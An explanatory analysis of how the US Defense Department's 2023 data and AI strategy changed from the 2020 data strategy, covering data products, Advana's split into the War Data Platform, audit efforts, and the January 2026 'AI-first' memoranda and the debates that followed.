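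The Department of the Air Force uses both "data asset" and "data product" and explains most clearly how they relate. Its data domains turn data assets into data products. On this view, the asset is the raw material and the product is what a team has prepared for others. The Air Force also defines a data asset as "shared" and "inexhaustible", so there is little reason to hoard it.

Local responsibility for data also predated the 2023 strategy. The 2020 strategy had data stewards, custodians and functional data managers. It called for officials to resolve problems "at the lowest level possible" and referred to users as "customers". The central team that the CDAO argued against was more like the Advana platform than anything in the 2020 rules.

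The real change was in what data managers owe to users. In 2020, a functional data manager could do the job by carrying out policy. Martell told Congress that a data product manager's job is "never done", because users' needs keep changing and the manager has to keep working with them. Ownership also became more visible in at least one military department. Each Air Force data domain is to have a principal, a general or senior civilian executive, who speaks for it and tries to secure its funding. That is a stronger position than most data stewards have had. Even so, the Air Force's data was still far from being a product in the CDAO's sense in April 2026, when the service counted "insufficient customer service orientation in data support" among its problems and acknowledged that poor tagging and cataloging had left most of its data undiscoverable.

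### The rest of the 2020 framework

The table traces the other principles and the four essential capabilities of 2020 into the 2023 strategy, along with VAULTIS and the asset principle.

| 2020 provision | Result | What the 2023 strategy contains |
|---|---|---|
| VAULTIS goals | Kept | The seven attributes, with questions in place of objectives |
| Data is a strategic asset | Reworded | Data is a product and an "enterprise resource" |
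| Collective data stewardship | Moved | The three roles appear in a question under "visible"; domain owners and product teams manage the data |
| Data ethics | Moved | Mostly part of Responsible AI, with a brief mention under data management |
| Data collection | Partly absent | Integrity covers the data's origin, but no rule requires capture and tagging at creation |
| Enterprise-wide access | Reworded | A culture of sharing "under appropriate circumstances" |
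| Data for AI training | Absent | Only a mention of a "data and model catalog" |
| Data fit for purpose | Reworded | Users' needs are the basis of data quality |
| Design for compliance | Partly absent | Automation is part of the infrastructure goal, but the threat to funding and authorization is gone |
| Architecture | Moved | Part of the infrastructure goal |
| Standards | Moved | Spread across several goals and the conformity dimension |
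| Governance | Kept | A goal of its own, extended to analytics and AI |
| Talent and culture | Kept | A goal of its own |

Two of these changes made the rules less strict. The 2020 strategy required officials to have a legal or policy basis for withholding data. The new wording, "under appropriate circumstances", is a much easier test to meet, although Hicks's 2021 order to maximize sharing remained in force and limited the effect. The department also dropped its threat against systems that ignored data policy and instead promised "minimally prescriptive" governance. That suits a federated organization, but it gave the CDAO less leverage over reluctant programs.

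The most surprising gap concerns AI training data and models. In 2020 the Department of Defense predicted that labeled training data and the models built from it would become its "most valuable digital assets". It promised a framework for managing both throughout their lives. The framework was to provide "protected visibility", which presumably meant that developers across the department could learn what existed without everyone being able to open it, and "responsible brokerage", or a controlled way of arranging access.

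The 2023 strategy, which was supposed to bring data and AI together, neither repeats this promise nor reports that anyone kept it. It mentions the data and model catalog only as a resource for speeding up purchases. A developer can use a catalog to find out that a model for recognizing vehicles exists. A framework covering the model's whole life would also need to specify who may copy the training images, who has to approve retraining, and when the model is too old to use.

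The CDAO worked on parts of the problem elsewhere. It planned model catalogs and a labeling service, and its 2024 blueprint includes machine-readable "bills of materials" that record the components and origins of data sets and algorithms. The department may have expected these tools and its Responsible AI policies to take the place of the promised framework.

The quality dimensions fill only part of the gap. The question about poisoned data applies to AI because an adversary could corrupt a model by tampering with its training data. But much of the checklist is about rows, columns and empty fields, which suits a table of spare parts better than a collection of drone images. An image collection can have no duplicates, no gaps and perfect file formats, and still contain almost no pictures taken in snow. The closest test for this problem is a question under completeness about whether the data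 has "sufficient breadth" for its purpose, and the developer has to work out what that means for a model.

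## How the strategy was to be carried out, and what was delivered

The CDAO led the work on the 2023 strategy through the CDAO Council, a group of deputy-level officials from the military departments, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff, the National Guard Bureau and the Secretary's staff. Many of the organizations that had to change their data practices were therefore represented on the council that oversaw the change.

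### From penalties to agreement

In 2020 the Department of Defense intended to check every Component's plan against common measures, but in 2023 it asked for much less at the start.

| | 2020 Data Strategy | 2023 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| What each Component owed | A measurable implementation plan | The name of a responsible team or office, within 60 days |
| How far the work could vary | One vocabulary and one set of metrics for all plans | By mission, applicable law and self-assessed data maturity |
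| Who chose the measures | The council of data officers | The CDAO and its council, by agreement with the Components |
| Pressure on reluctant programs | Loss of funding or of authorization to operate | No stated penalty |
| Review | Progress against milestones | A yearly review by the CDAO, reported through its council |

The lighter approach suited an organization whose parts were at very different stages. A command with a handful of data specialists and a military department with thousands of systems would gain little from the same checklist. The CDAO also wanted to measure outcomes, whereas under the 2020 rules a Component could have satisfied its overseers for some time with a good plan. The figures were to be collected automatically from authoritative sources, meaning the official records on a subject. Where no such source existed, the CDAO would help build one.

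Components could be too lenient with themselves because they assessed their own maturity, tailored their work to that assessment and had a say in the measures of success. The CDAO did not specify what would happen if it and a Component disagreed.

The Pentagon may have had little choice but to drop the 2020 strategy's threats. When the Chief Data Officer's staff moved to the CDAO in 2022, the Chief Information Officer kept the powers over IT investment, so the new office could not have carried out those threats alone. The threats also had a weakness, because refusing to authorize a system over its data formats withholds it from the troops who need it.

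### Which promises were kept

The Components had until 1 January 2024 to name a responsible office. The strategy did not require them to copy the CDAO's structure, but by 2026 the Air Force and the Navy each had a chief data and AI officer.

The CDAO's clearest product was the *Data Mesh Reference Architecture*, published in March 2024, four months after the strategy. Two years later, the Department of the Air Force aligned its design with it. Each data domain would publish its products to a shared marketplace with a catalog, search tools, access controls and a gateway for requests between systems. Much of this was still only planned in April 2026, when the Air Force reported that it lacked a self-service catalog, among other things.

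The CDAO had also promised expanded implementation guidance, further appendices and performance measures. The measures were to track the strategy's goals and five military outcomes:

- awareness and understanding of the battlespace
- adaptive planning and use of forces
- fast, precise and resilient "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it)
- resilient supply and maintenance
- efficient business operations

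Outsiders cannot easily check these promises, because the CDAO owed its yearly review to its own council and not to the public. The reference list in the Air Force's 2026 strategy includes the 2024 blueprint and both department strategies, but no implementation guidance or performance measures for the 2023 strategy. This is weak evidence that such papers don't exist, since the CDAO may have circulated them internally. The department instructions on data sharing in the same list date from December 2017 and June 2020, before either strategy.

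### What the Air Force and Navy reported in 2026

The Air Force, whose strategy also covers the Space Force, called most of its data undiscoverable and "inaccessible", so most of it failed the first two VAULTIS tests. It gave no percentage and did not explain how it reached this judgment. The Air Force had a reason to stress its problems, since it was asking its leaders for money, but the admission is hard to dismiss because it describes the service's own failure to do what the department had asked for since 2020.

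One problem on its list was that the Air Force did not sufficiently require data sources to offer an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to request data from another. Hicks had ordered automated interfaces in the Data Decrees of May 2021, but the order was not enough by itself. The Air Force blamed weak standards and enforcement, but also a lack of money, staff and attention from senior leaders, so stricter enforcement from the Pentagon would have addressed only some of the causes.

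The Air Force found that demand for ready-made visual displays competed with work on the underlying data, which led to "flawed insights, poor decision-making, and a loss of trust". This complicates the CDAO's advice to build a dashboard before a model and let use improve the data, because use improves the data only if someone corrects errors at the source. Otherwise, the dashboard makes bad data look more reliable than it is.

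The Air Force plans to work on these problems into 2031. It wants to increase the share of its data that authorized users can easily access, but its strategy doesn't set a numerical target.

The Navy set firmer dates. In 2026, Acting Secretary Hung Cao approved a seven-page strategy containing more than a dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*. By the end of December 2026, the Navy is to set up an "AI War Council" to rank uses of AI and approve in advance how rules on data sharing and classification may change in wartime. The Navy is also to double its number of qualified data engineers, data scientists and AI engineers by September 2029.

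The Navy's six goals cover operational AI, data readiness, infrastructure, governance, workforce and partnerships, the same subjects as the 2023 strategy's six goals. The Navy may have borrowed the structure, or any plan of this kind may end up with similar headings.

### Advana, the War Data Platform and the audit

Martell told Congress in March 2023 that Advana had more than 390 data sources and 31,000 users, which is the best baseline for the platform from the year the strategy was released. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office added that Advana held almost two petabytes of data (two million gigabytes) and served more than 190 organizations. The office also credited Advana with saving more than $11 billion through "improved auditability", but did not show how it calculated the figure.

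Growth had brought its own trouble by 2026. In the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), a memorandum of 9 January, the Deputy Secretary wrote that Advana had developed a complex architecture that the department now had to "rationalize". He split it into three programs:

- The War Data Platform took over the core layer that brings data together, and would give AI developers across the department standard access to it.
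- Advana for Financial Management kept the tools for the financial audit.
- War Data Platform Application Services would sort through all other Advana applications and help their owners move to the new platform.

The split partly reversed the 2022 merger, which had taken Advana from the Comptroller. Under the memorandum, the Comptroller chooses the financial program's manager and has as much control over the program as a military service would.

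The CDAO kept the War Data Platform, but in 2025 the department had placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. *Elizabeth Chirico*, the CDAO's official profile of the platform's director, describes the platform as part of that organization. One under secretary was now responsible for both AI research and AI ready for operational trials, which Hicks had separated in 2022.

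The audit is one of the few outside tests of the department's data. Auditors check whether the data is accurate, complete and traceable by selecting entries in the accounts and asking for the records behind them. The department had failed eight times to obtain a clean opinion on its accounts as a whole, according to *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026). It now aims for a clean opinion in fiscal year 2027 on its working capital fund, through which parts of the department sell each other supplies and services, and on all its accounts in fiscal year 2028.

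Comptroller Jules Hurst told Vincent that the department could not repair all its financial systems in two years. Instead, it copies their data into the War Data Platform. Officials identified 70 systems that account for most of the financial data and set up regular feeds from them. Databricks software takes in the data, and staff then use Palantir's Foundry to check that each transaction is correct and complete. Accenture Federal Services is integrating the platform under a five-year order worth more than $821 million.

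This may well be the quickest way to pass an audit, but it is nearly the opposite of the 2023 approach, in which the people nearest to the data would maintain it. If a depot records a $40,000 engine as $4,000 and an analyst corrects the figure only in the platform, the depot's own system will still be wrong, and so will any maintenance model that draws on it. Hurst said the department would also stop using "material weaknesses", serious faults in financial controls, as its main measure of progress before 2028, though he still wanted to fix them in the long term.

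The platform made some progress in September, when it received an unmodified SOC-1 Type 2 opinion, according to Newsroom America. For this type of opinion, an outside auditor tests over several months whether a service that handles other organizations' financial data has working controls. The opinion is good evidence that the platform does not corrupt data, but not that the data was correct when it arrived.

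In November Hurst said that about 56% of the department's assets were under clean opinions, the first time the share had passed half. The figure covers only financial statements, so it doesn't measure the state of intelligence or targeting data. It will also be difficult to compare with later years, because the department is merging 25 separate opinions into eight and an independent accounting firm is replacing its Inspector General as overseer of the audit after fiscal year 2026.

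### The January 2026 memorandum

The order to split Advana was part of a larger package. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes three coordinated memoranda of 9 January on AI, data and innovation. In the AI memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department of War to become an "AI-first" force. He built the plan around seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil, which gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial AI models, and a project on AI agents for battle management.

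Hegseth set many more deadlines than the CDAO had in 2023:

| Order | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver current data catalogs to the CDAO | Military departments and other Components | 8 February 2026 |
| Name a lead for AI integration | Service chiefs and combatant commanders | 8 February 2026 |
| Submit plans for hiring and developing AI talent | Components | 10 March 2026 |
| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of AI models | CDAO | 9 April 2026 |
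| Put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | 8 July 2026 |
| Demonstrate the seven projects to users | Project leaders | 9 July 2026 |

Hicks had already ordered Components to catalog their data in 2021, and Hegseth now told the CDAO to enforce her Data Decrees. He also gave the CDAO a new power to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", within security guidelines. For example, if the CDAO asks the Navy for ship repair records for a team building a maintenance model, and the Navy refuses, it has seven days to justify the refusal to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Under Secretary can resolve the matter or take it to the Deputy Secretary. Under the 2023 strategy, the team would have depended much more on the Navy's willingness to share.

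Hegseth also made continued funding depend largely on results, which the CDAO was to measure by how fast the projects put AI into use, how much people used it and how it affected missions. Speed and use are easier to measure than effect on a mission, so there is a danger that they will carry more weight. Martell had spent much of 2023 trying to move officials away from measuring effort.

The memorandum's orders on data cover access and set no standard for quality. Hegseth's view of risk also differed from that of the earlier strategies. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The 2020 strategy had planned to enforce data policy through authorizations to operate, whereas Hegseth listed them, along with testing, among the possible "blockers" to AI. He also set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not based in statute.

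He redefined Responsible AI to mean that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and must use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications. He neither repeated nor revoked the five ethical principles behind the old definition. He told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. That guidance presumably includes the 2023 strategy, although he did not name it.

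### Supporters and critics

In the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and that the department had to keep pace with American industry. The Air Force's experience supports part of this argument, since five years of guidance had not opened up most of its data and a stronger power to demand it was a reasonable next step. That experience is not a reason to weaken testing, though, because hard-to-find data has often had few users to notice its errors.

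INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University, treats the strategy as a deliberate effort to join military modernization with economic competition. In their versions of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, the House and Senate armed services committees wanted faster adoption, and the paper notes that they also wanted frameworks for governing AI and teams to oversee and assess models.

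A dispute over suppliers' restrictions became public within weeks of the rule on them. In February 2026 the administration labeled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to loosen limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) argues that the episode exposed how far the military depends on a few technology companies. Anthropic's models had been the first on classified networks, and the military was reportedly struggling to remove them from critical systems. Michael concluded instead that no private company should set the rules for the armed forces.

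Both lessons point to the danger of being locked in to one vendor, which the CDAO warned about in 2023. A contract that permits any lawful use gives the department more freedom in how it uses a supplier's model, but does not make that supplier easier to replace. Hegseth's order addresses that problem more directly by requiring new AI systems to have modular interfaces, which other companies can connect to without the original contractor's help.

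Other critics were concerned about openness. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programs would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change followed an order by President Trump that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's new website named only two of its leaders. Spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and control. Savan Kong, a former department official, told Vincent that removing such information "makes a hard transition even harder". Its removal also makes it harder for outsiders to learn who is now responsible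 for the 2023 commitments.

### Where the 2023 strategy stands

The 2023 strategy was still in use in April 2026, three months after Hegseth's memorandum. The Air Force cited it as current guidance, alongside a "2026 Data Strategy for the Department of War (pending)". Air Force staff had read a draft of the pending strategy to make sure their own strategy would agree with it. The Air Force text keeps VAULTIS, data products and decentralized data domains, so the draft probably did not reject them.

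The department does not appear to have released the new data strategy by early December 2026. Until it does, the 2023 strategy remains the latest published strategy for the department's data as a whole, while the January memorandum takes priority on AI. If the department releases the new strategy, data and AI will have separate strategies, as they did before 2023.
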